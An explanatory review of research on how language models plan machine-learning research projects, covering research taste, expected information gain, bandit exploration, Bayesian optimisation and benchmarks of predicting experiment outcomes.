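# How well language models plan long research projects and choose experiments

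## What running a research programme involves

Research in machine learning is mostly experimental. A researcher has an idea for training a model differently, trains one that way, compares it with a model trained the usual way, and uses the result to decide what to try next. A research programme is a series of such experiments, run over weeks or months to answer one question. Software built on language models can now do most of the practical work. People disagree about whether it can also decide what to investigate, choose which experiment to run first, and identify when an approach has failed.

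### Models, agents and budgets

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces text, including computer code, by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, receives the result as text, and then issues the next command. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or the harness in some papers. It supplies the tools, a memory, standing instructions and sometimes subagents, which are additional copies of the model that do part of the job.

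Two budgets limit what an agent can do. A token budget, usually set in dollars, caps how much text the model reads and writes, and a compute budget caps how long its experiments can run on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent $3,000 of credit for the model, separate credit for GPUs, and six days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experiment choice, allows 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and does not limit tokens. An agent can use less compute by reasoning at length before each experiment, but this uses more tokens.

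A few more terms recur from here on.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Research loop | The cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next |
| Research taste | The ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their outcomes |
| Pilot experiment | A small, cheap test that helps to decide whether a larger one is worth its cost |
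| Backtracking | Abandoning an approach that is failing and returning to an earlier choice |
| Inductive bias | The assumptions that make a learner prefer one explanation over others that fit the same data |
| Fixed-goal task | A task whose success is a score that a program computes from the submitted work |
| Open research question | A question for which the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer |
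| Compute multiplier | The compute an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needs; at 2, the model needs half as much |
| 50% time horizon | The length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time |

### A six-week project

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. Their accounts fit the research loop, in which a hypothesis leads to an experiment and the result leads to a new hypothesis. One researcher had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. The example below is a similar project, but its details are illustrative.

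Suppose a researcher has six weeks and 1,000 GPU-hours to work on sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of them.

The researcher still has to turn this topic into a specific question. Asking how much faster a model can run without getting worse will produce a number that holds for that one model. Asking which earlier tokens a model needs will take longer and may produce nothing, but an answer could carry over to other models. One of Owen's interviewees described this stage as finding out what the important problem is and where there is headroom for progress. The researcher also has to do some reading, since someone may have already published the answer.

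Suppose the researcher chooses the second question and must now decide *which hypotheses* are worth testing. One is that nearby tokens are enough, because information can pass from layer to layer inside the model. Another is that the model also needs a few distant tokens, which differ for each text. These hypotheses are useful together because they predict different results. If a text states a fact in the first paragraph and asks about it in the last, a model restricted to nearby tokens should answer correctly under the first hypothesis and fail under the second.

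Researchers rarely have such a neat pair on the first day. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, and puts hypothesis-testing only in the third stage. The aim of exploration is to gain information. He argues that junior researchers get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis. In this example, exploration might mean spending a week looking at which tokens an existing model attends to, with no claim in mind.

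The next choice is which pilot to run. Fast GPU code for sparse attention could take two weeks to write. A quicker pilot computes all the comparisons as usual and blanks out the ones that the sparse version would skip. The model runs no faster, but its output quality matches what the fast version would give, and the pilot takes only a day of coding and perhaps 20 GPU-hours on a small model. If quality collapses, nobody needs to write the fast code. The pilot can also be too small. A tiny model may fail the distant-fact test even with full attention, and then testing it with sparse attention would show nothing, so a careful researcher runs the full-attention version first.

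With about 900 GPU-hours left, the researcher has to decide how much compute to give each further experiment. The remaining hours are enough for either one 900-hour run, which would show whether the result holds in a larger model, or nine 100-hour runs. The nine runs would test three sparse patterns from three random starting points each, to show whether the differences between patterns exceed the ordinary variation between runs.

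By week four, the nearby-tokens pattern performs slightly worse than full attention, and more tuning keeps narrowing the gap without closing it. Deciding whether to stop is unpleasant because either choice can waste the remaining two weeks. In a companion essay, *My Research Process*, Nanda advises researchers to be ruthless about dropping weaker directions, but warns that those who switch all the time will learn nothing. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they aren't enough to decide whether to drop the nearby-tokens pattern.

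The last part is deciding *what to conclude*. If the pattern fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, or the training settings may suit only full attention. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem about agents: when an agent reports that a method did not work, the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. Good results need the same suspicion. A sparse model may beat the baseline only because the researcher tuned it for three weeks and never tuned the baseline. The data fit several explanations, and the researcher chooses among them partly by inductive bias.

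### Judgment and implementation

The italicised decisions require judgment. Writing the masking code and the fast GPU code, loading the data and restarting crashed jobs are implementation, which a competent programmer could do from written instructions without knowing the project's purpose. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same distinction between implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) and research taste.

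Definitions of taste overlap but differ in scope. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, defines it as judging, before the outcomes are known, which experiments are worth running, which is close to the sense in the table above. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, include the choice of what to read. Jaffe and Sherburn include the interpretation of results, and Nanda adds the ability to notice anomalies that deserve a second look. A model might rank proposals well but misread experimental results, so a score for "taste" means little unless one knows which of these abilities the test measured.

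Implementation takes most of the hours. Owen's interviewees described planning as quick and engineering as slow, even for senior people. He showed them a sample test in which an AI system must put sparse attention into an existing model, retrain it briefly and measure the result. One researcher thought that a system able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Much of the gap comes from how much of each person's work is already specified when they receive it. Hours are a poor measure of the value of judgment, since a choice that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next three weeks of coding are useful.

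The two kinds of work are also harder to separate than a definition suggests. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Epoch AI (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates the automation of each separately. In practice, the two kinds of work affect each other. Someone who knows how long a run takes will plan different experiments from someone who has to guess, and an unnoticed bug corrupts the result that the researcher then has to interpret.

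People who build an automated research system can also make some of the research decisions themselves, in the scaffold. For example, in the version of The AI Scientist that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described, a language model starts from a small working program, brainstorms ideas for changing it, and rates each idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system discards ideas that a literature search shows to be too close to existing work. A coding assistant then plans a list of experiments and runs them in order, trying up to four times to fix each one that crashes. After each experiment it writes notes and revises the plan, for at most five rounds, and then it drafts a paper. The model therefore chose the idea and the next experiment, while the designers chose the starting program, the small scale of the experiments and, through the five-round limit, how long any line of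 work could last.

### Fixed goals and open questions

Sparse attention could also be turned into a fixed-goal task. An agent would get a model and have to find the fastest training run that keeps error on unseen text below a stated value. A program could time the run, check the error and score the result. No program exists that can score answers to the question of which tokens a model needs. The researcher has to decide what evidence would settle that question, and other people then have to judge whether the evidence settles it.

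Success on the first kind of task does not establish success on the second, mainly because whoever wrote the task has already made several of the decisions, including what question to ask and how to measure a good answer. An automatic score also makes hill-climbing effective, which means making changes and keeping those that raise the score. An agent that tries two hundred variants and keeps the best can beat a person who tries five well-chosen ones, and the final score does not reflect how much judgment went into it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent cannot use hill-climbing to come up with a set of candidate hypotheses, or to recognise that an approach has failed and that it should start over.

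Errors are also harder to see in open-ended research. In a fixed-goal task, a mistake leads to a poor score, often within hours. In the open version of the sparse-attention project, a pilot too small to detect anything produces a null result, which the model can then report in a paper as if it were a finding.

Fixed-goal tasks still require judgment. When one attempt uses ten of the forty available GPU-hours, the choice of attempt matters a great deal, so a benchmark like TasteVal can use automatic scores and still measure something about taste. It is also unclear how much of the work at the leading AI companies consists of open questions. Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents completed all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but produced papers that the original researchers rejected, say they do not know. If most of the companies' work is hill-climbing on well-specified objectives,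 fixed-goal results are better evidence about the pace of AI progress than the contrast above suggests.

### From running experiments to choosing them

Researchers turned to the question of judgment only after agents had become fairly good at everything else. In August 2024, Lu and colleagues presented The AI Scientist as the first system to take machine-learning research from idea to finished paper, at less than $15 a paper. The favourable verdict on those papers came from an automated reviewer that the same team had built. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Nature*, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, that they had sent three papers to human reviewers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance before they withdrew it as planned. The result is real, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against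 32% at the main conference, and the team had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. The remaining faults they list include naive ideas and a lack of methodological rigour, which better coding alone would not fix. In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees had expected engineering tasks to drive automation over the following five years. By autumn 2026, however, researchers were building tests of taste in quick succession, among them IdeaTaste, TasteVal, rTaste, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026). Zhong and colleagues give as the reason that taste remains far less understood than the ability to execute.

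Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will take over AI research, which needs computing power as well as labour. Choosing better experiments would let agents learn more from the same GPUs, while only writing code faster would leave them waiting for GPUs to run their experiments. The researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named better experimental design and prioritisation among the ways around this limit, and thought abundant AI labour might speed up progress by 2 to 20 times.

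## Working out what an experiment is worth

The researcher with 900 GPU-hours left has to compare experiments before knowing their results. Statisticians use two measures to compare them. Expected information gain is how much an experiment is expected to reduce the experimenter's uncertainty, and expected value of information is how much it is expected to improve the next decision. A researcher can choose well without calculating either, but together they give a standard for judging a person's or a model's choices.

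### Information and decisions

Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has probability *p* of working. Her uncertainty, or entropy, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when she is certain either way. The expected information gain of an experiment *x* is her present uncertainty minus the uncertainty she expects to have after seeing the result *y*:

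$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big]$$

Here θ is whatever she wants to know, and the second term averages over the possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She learns nothing about θ from an experiment whose result would be the same whatever θ is. For example, the tiny sparse-attention model fails the distant-fact test even with full attention, so testing it would give the same result under both hypotheses.

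The expected value of information depends on what she could do next. If *a* is one of her options and *U(a)* is its payoff, then

$$\mathrm{EVI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The first term is the payoff of the best option once she knows the result, averaged over results. The second is the payoff of the best option if she has to choose now. If she would choose the same option whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the experiment is worth nothing to that decision, however much she learns from it.

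Experiments differ in price, so the useful quantity is either measure divided by cost, such as bits per GPU-hour.

### A pilot, worked through

Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of working. A conclusive test takes 20 GPU-hours, while a pilot takes 2. The pilot passes 80% of ideas that work and 20% of ideas that don't.

Out of 100 such ideas, 20 work, and 16 of those pass the pilot. Of the 80 that don't work, 16 also pass. Half of the 32 ideas that pass therefore work, so a pass raises the chance that an idea works from 20% to 50%. Of the 68 that fail the pilot, 4 would have worked, so a fail lowers the chance to about 6%.

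The researcher starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A pass raises it to 1 bit, because she was fairly sure the idea would fail and now thinks it is equally likely to work or fail. A fail lowers it to 0.32 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.54 bits, so the pilot gains about 0.18 bits. The table compares the pilot with the full test and with a weaker pilot that passes only half of working ideas.

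| Test | GPU-hours | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail | Bits gained | Bits per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2 | 50% | 6% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Weaker pilot | 2 | 38% | 13.5% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Full test | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.036 |

The first pilot gives two and a half times as much information per hour as the full test, so she should run it first. She'll still need the full test for ideas that pass. With 1,000 GPU-hours and plenty of ideas, she could run the full test alone on 50 ideas and find about 10 that work. Piloting first takes 8.4 GPU-hours per idea on average, so she could test about 119 ideas and find 19 that work, though she would wrongly discard about 5 others that also work.

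Expected value of information gives a similar answer in this case, but it depends on how much time the idea would save. Suppose a working idea would save 80 GPU-hours later on. Without a pilot, the full test would save 16 hours on average and take 20 to run, so she should drop the idea. After a pass, the full test would save 40 hours on average, a net gain of 20. The pilot passes 32% of the time, so it is worth 6.4 hours and takes 2. Now suppose the idea would save 400 hours. Then the full test is worth running even after a failed pilot, because a 6% chance of saving 400 hours is worth more than 20 hours. The pilot yields the same 0.18 bits as before, but it can't change what she does, so she should skip it.

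A fail on the weaker pilot is easy to misread. It lowers the chance that the idea works from 20% to 13.5%, which hardly justifies dropping it. If the idea would save 200 hours, the full test is still worth running after this result, though not after a fail on the better pilot. Someone with many untested ideas might reasonably try those first, but she shouldn't record that this one doesn't work. Research agents have made this mistake, rejecting hypotheses prematurely in tests on open research questions.

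A researcher has to estimate the 20% and the 80% used in this arithmetic, either from experience with similar experiments or by guessing. An agent that overestimates how reliable its pilot experiments are will discard good ideas even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Exploring and exploiting

A researcher running a series of experiments also has to decide how long to stay with what already works. Exploitation means using the next run on the best option so far, for example by tuning the sparse pattern that has performed best. Exploration means trying something less well understood, which will probably do worse but might do better.

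The multi-armed bandit is the standard problem for studying this choice. A player faces several buttons, each with its own unknown average payoff, and learns about a button only by pressing it. Regret is the reward the player loses compared with pressing the best button every time.

A greedy player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the best average, and can get stuck on a worse button permanently. Suppose the best button pays out 60% of the time but pays nothing on its first press, while a worse button pays on its first. The worse button's average may fall later, but it will never reach zero, so the player never returns to the best one.

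The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) avoids the trap by giving little-tried buttons a bonus. In the form set out in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), it picks the button *a* with the highest value of

$$\hat{R}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_t(a)}}$$

where the first term is the button's average reward so far, *t* is the number of the current press and *n* is how often the player has pressed that button. By press 100, a button with 50 presses has a bonus of 0.43 and one with 5 presses has a bonus of 1.36. Regret under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of presses, and no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. Thompson sampling, another common baseline, draws a plausible payoff for each button from the player's current beliefs and presses the button with the highest draw.

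Bandit problems are a rough model of research. Every press counts towards the player's score, while a researcher mostly cares about the best method found by the end. If anything, this difference is a reason for the researcher to explore more.

### How language models play bandits

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Each run allowed 100 presses, and the team varied the prompt. Total reward over so few presses is mostly noise, so the team counted as failures the runs in which the player never pressed the best button in the second half. UCB failed in 2% of runs, Thompson sampling in 1% and the greedy rule in 48%. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt failed in 5 runs out of 10.

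Only GPT-4 explored properly, and only with one prompt, which hinted at the need to explore, told the model to reason before answering, and replaced the list of past presses with a summary of each button's count and average. In 40 longer runs of 200 presses, this version failed 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the same prompt with the raw list. Its median reward was no higher, probably because 200 presses are too few to make up for the reward lost while exploring. When some other prompts asked GPT-4 for probabilities instead of a choice, it explored too much and kept pressing all five buttons about equally.

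These models are from 2023 and the result is out of date, but the point about summaries still matters. Summarising a research log is much harder than averaging the results for five buttons, because experiments are rarely repeats of each other, so someone has to decide which results belong together.

A year later, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked at why models explore so little. They gave Google's small open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, 50 presses each. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 6.5 of them on average, almost all within the first ten presses, and then settled on the best of those. With twenty buttons, the largest model never tried more than half. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided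 this but was still greedy.

The same team also asked whether the models knew a better strategy. They told the largest one to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value for each button and then act on the result. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. A sensible plan in a research agent's notes is therefore weak evidence about which experiment it will run.

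Several remedies helped:

- Forcing the model to try every button once at the start made the most difference, and brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB. The model could use the information once it had it, but it didn't go and collect it.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12%. Adding a reward for each untried button during training raised the share from about 50% to 70%.
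- Training the smallest model on examples of UCB's play gave it roughly UCB's regret.

Adding randomness to the output helps less. GPT-4 with the plain prompt still failed in 4 out of 10 runs when Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised its temperature, the setting that controls randomness. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also reports that, in two-button bandits, a higher temperature changed how the choices looked but not the underlying strategy. Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues in which models with reasoning switched on played simple bandits more like people do, but still had trouble exploring deliberately in more complex settings.

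### Choosing informative experiments

In a bandit task, the agent gains information only as a by-product of seeking reward. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the choice of experiments more directly, using ten small simulated worlds built from real scientific models. In one, the agent looks for hidden sources by measuring signal strength at points it chooses. In another, it offers a simulated person money now or more money later, and tries to predict which the person will choose. The agent gets up to ten experiments. Because the designers know the equations behind each world, they can calculate the expected information gain of each experiment the agent chooses. They compare this with the gain from the best of 100 randomly drawn experiments, which is a strong baseline but not a true optimum.

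GPT-4o came closest to that baseline among the six models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but all of them struggled on some worlds. Ten experiments cut GPT-4o's error on a falcon population from 1.95 to −0.57, on a scale where lower is better and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On the money choices, its error rose from 0.32 to 0.87. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the increase to the model reading too much into a few observations. Telling the models what the experiment was about often made them worse, in some cases because they kept a strong initial assumption after the data contradicted it.

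They also tried letting GPT-4o write a statistical model of the data and use it to guide its experiments. This didn't consistently help, because GPT-4o tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which pairs a language model with Bayesian experimental design, uses seven of the ten worlds. It leaves out the two in which a language model plays the human participants, because these test that model's preferences more than any scientific mechanism.

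Tests with much newer models have had mixed results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on published biology data. Each case starts from a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees descriptions of 16 related experiments with the results hidden, and chooses which result to reveal first. The team compared choosing at random, asking a model to pick, and calculating expected information gain.

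The calculation works like the pilot example. It uses Ibis0, a version of the open model Qwen3 that the team trained to give accurate probabilities. For each candidate experiment, Ibis0 estimates the chance that the result will support that experiment's own hypothesis. A second model then makes up one result that supports this hypothesis and one that doesn't. Ibis0 estimates how much each result would change the probability it assigns to the main hypothesis, and the program averages the two changes, weighted by the chance of each kind of result.

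| How the first experiment was chosen | Bits gained |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| By asking a model (best result among those tested) | 0.062 |
| By calculating expected information gain | 0.155 |

The frontier models chose better than chance, but gained well under half as much as the calculation did. Ibis0 did no better than the others when asked to pick an experiment directly, without the calculation. Good probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate each option's value.

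The factor of 2.5 overstates the practical gap. Igoe and colleagues measured the bits with a version of Ibis0, which may favour a method built on Ibis0. When they tracked how quickly belief in the right answer rose over the whole series, the calculation needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. In one of the three areas of biology, the best methods of both kinds did equally well. The test also assumes that every experiment takes the same resources, so it can't show whether a model would choose a 2-hour pilot when one is worth running.

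The frontier models also had trouble with the inputs to the calculation. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but the probabilities they gave were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. They also changed their beliefs more than each new result justified. Putting their probabilities straight into the formula would give unreliable values. Other groups skip the formula and train models to select experiments directly.

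### Handing the choice to an optimiser

If models are poor at weighing exploration, one remedy is to let another program do it. Bayesian optimisation is the usual method. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, fits the results so far and gives each untried option a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ, which is larger for options unlike anything already tried. A formula then picks the next experiment. One common formula is UCB again, now in the form μ + √β·σ. With β set to 4, an option with a predicted score of 70 and an uncertainty of 10 gets 90, and beats a safer one with a predicted 80 and an uncertainty of 2, which gets 84. Another is expected improvement, which averages how far an option might exceed the best score so far, *f\**, and counts any shortfall as zero:

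$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(x) - f^\star)\big]$$

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with optimisers of this kind on seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. Almost every result in the datasets was already known. In one, a chemical reaction has 1,728 possible combinations of ingredients and conditions, and the model gets 50 experiments in ten batches of five. A score of 0 matches random choice, and a score of 1 matches the best optimiser on that dataset. The models beat the best optimiser on two datasets, but no set-up reached 1 on average.

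The models' written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but how much a model wrote about exploring was almost unrelated to how new or unusual its chosen experiments were. The models kept proposing small variations on combinations already in their prompts. Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap because they think the models do act on the intention to explore but can't tell which experiments would be informative. They distinguish it from the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the study's measures, which fits this interpretation. However, the interpretation depends on a second language model's judgement of the written reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect how the first model chose its experiments.

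Giving the models the optimiser as a tool made them about half as cautious. When the list of past results was also removed, so that they could learn from the data only through the tool, they became about as cautious as Thompson sampling. Similarly, GPT-4 explored well only when it had a summary in place of the raw history. However, neither adding the tool nor removing the history clearly raised the models' scores. Scores with and without the history differed from dataset to dataset, and exploring further doesn't help when the best option is close to a good one already found.

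*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave agents one year and four compartments in a simulated greenhouse to find the most profitable way to grow a crop that takes 180 days. It tested three cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, on 48 sites. The models' final choices earned between 28.0 and 29.6 euros per square metre. A standard grower's setting, used without any experiments, earned 29.3, and a Bayesian optimiser earned 33.6.

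However, that optimiser had two advantages that the models lacked. It started from the grower's setting, and its designers had fitted its assumptions on other sites. An earlier, plain version did worse than the grower's setting in a trial run, so the researchers replaced it. The better version still gained more from its year of experiments than the models did (4.3 euros over its starting point, against 1.3 to 2.7), but part of its lead came from the information people had built into it beforehand.

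In all of these tests, someone had also defined the options. The greenhouse optimiser chose values for six settings, such as day temperature and hours of artificial light, within fixed ranges. The chemistry optimisers chose from a complete list. Bayesian optimisation needs such a list or range, and a score to maximise. Expected information gain needs a set of hypotheses instead of a score, along with a probability for each result under each hypothesis. An explanation left out of that set can't gain probability from any result.

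In the sparse-attention project, an agent could let an optimiser set the number of nearby tokens, the number of distant tokens and the learning rate, and would probably get better results than by setting them itself. This would suit the fixed-goal version of the project well. The agent would still have to come up with the idea that distant tokens matter, work out that the pilot needs a full-attention run for comparison, and estimate what each experiment is likely to show.

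## Predicting an experiment's result before running it

Any estimate of an experiment's value starts with a guess about its result. In the earlier example, an idea that would save 80 GPU-hours was worth piloting at a 20% chance of working. If the chance had been 5%, passing the pilot would have raised it only to 17%, which is too low to justify the full test, so the pilot would not have been worth running. An agent that gives every idea the same chance of working can rank experiments only by how much compute they need.

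### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the ideas she rates at 70% work.

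Suppose three of ten ideas work, and two people forecast all ten:

- Ana gives every idea 30%. Her score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.
- Ben gives 80% to the three that work and 20% to the rest. His score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.04.

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for choosing between the ideas. Ben is too cautious, since all the ideas he gave an 80% chance worked and none of the ones he gave 20% did, but he separates the good ideas from the bad ones perfectly, an ability statisticians call discrimination. Anyone with a record of Ben's past forecasts could correct his probabilities, but no correction would make Ana's useful for choosing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were a little like Ben, in that they ranked biology hypotheses better than they estimated each one's probability.

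### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five frontier models to predict how much a proposed change would alter a score. To generate ideas with known results, they took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle machine-learning contests, such as predicting taxi fares and detecting toxic comments. For each task they chose a working solution that scored near the middle of the contest's leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that solution, coded and ran them, and then proposed two more changes to each of the four new solutions. This gave 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. The team dropped 19 because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

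To get enough failures, the team asked the models to design half of their ideas to lower the score while still looking like something a competent researcher might suggest. The models often misjudged their own proposals. Ideas meant to raise the score did so 88% of the time for Fable 5.1, 62% for Astra and 52% for Kimi K3.

The team then gave each forecasting model the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and asked it to predict the new score. Because a score change of 0.01 can be large on one task and small on another, the team divided each score change by σ, the standard deviation of all the score changes on that task. The table shows the results with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

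| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 36% |

R² measures how closely predicted and actual changes follow a straight line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect fit. The last column is an estimate, from a simple statistical model, of how much an agent would gain over the average idea by running only the idea that the forecaster ranked first. Picking at random would score 0%.

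All five models were better at predicting whether an idea would raise or lower the score than at predicting by how much. The size matters because most of the ideas barely changed the score, and an agent with time for one run needs to pick one of the few that raise it a lot. One such idea, in a contest to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed, was to add a column recording whether the giver's username was known. It raised the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had predicted a drop of 0.54σ. But Opus 5.5 also made large mistakes. Astra once tried to harm a dog-breed classifier by making its regularisation, a penalty on large weights, ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

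Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. With a slope of 0.61, the prediction for an actual gain of 2σ was only about 1.2σ. Some of this underestimation is reasonable, because a forecaster who is unsure which ideas will have large effects should predict modest ones, which puts the slope below 1. Dividing a model's R² by its slope gives how much the score actually rose, on average, for each extra 1σ the model predicted. The result is 0.8σ for Opus 5.5 and about 0.6σ for Kimi K3, so an agent that uses these forecasts should, if anything, scale them down.

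More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, and Fable 5.1 and Astra gained about 0.1 each, while the other two models hardly changed. Hiding the code change made the same three models' predictions worse. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of the differences from changing what the models were shown were within the margin of error.

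The team also checked whether an idea's result depended on which model wrote the code, and whether models favoured their own ideas. In a separate set of ideas, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented both their own ideas and the other's. The choice of model made little difference, with 58 of 66 pairs of results within 0.25σ of each other. Models also did not favour their own ideas. They were 0.01σ more optimistic about them than other models were (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ).

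Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and Astra's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. The team ran each idea only once, so luck explains some of the misses, and the best possible score is unknown. Including ideas designed to fail probably made the test easier than real use, where an agent has to rank ideas it expects to help. All runs had to finish within 15 minutes, so the results may not carry over to training large models.

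### Picking the better of two ideas

An agent choosing between two ideas only needs to predict which will do better. Forecasts are also involved in rTaste and the AI Research Preference Models, which concern choosing among proposals. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, which compares them on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the one that did better on most of them. The model reads a summary of each idea with the results removed. It answers twice, once with the ideas in each order, and is marked wrong if its choice changes. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, while picking one idea at random and choosing it both times would score 50%.

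GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that searched for related papers, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well. After the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier pairs, its accuracy rose to 77%.

They compared this system with 25 researchers on 45 difficult pairs from natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies software for human language. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, gives 27. With so few pairs, luck could account for much of the system's lead, particularly over the best researchers. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, which is a short time for a decision that might commit someone to weeks of work. Still, their majority vote did no better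 than chance, so the human standard on this task is low.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results from a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public NLP leaderboards. Models had to predict which idea in each pair did better on a particular benchmark, under the same rule about order. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

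The advantage disappeared on 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, where the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs also included close results, which the first test left out. GPT-5, which had no special training for the first test, also fell by 15 points, so the second set was probably harder for any model. Some of what the small model learned did carry over. Its best version, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 67.5% on a test set from Wen and colleagues, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

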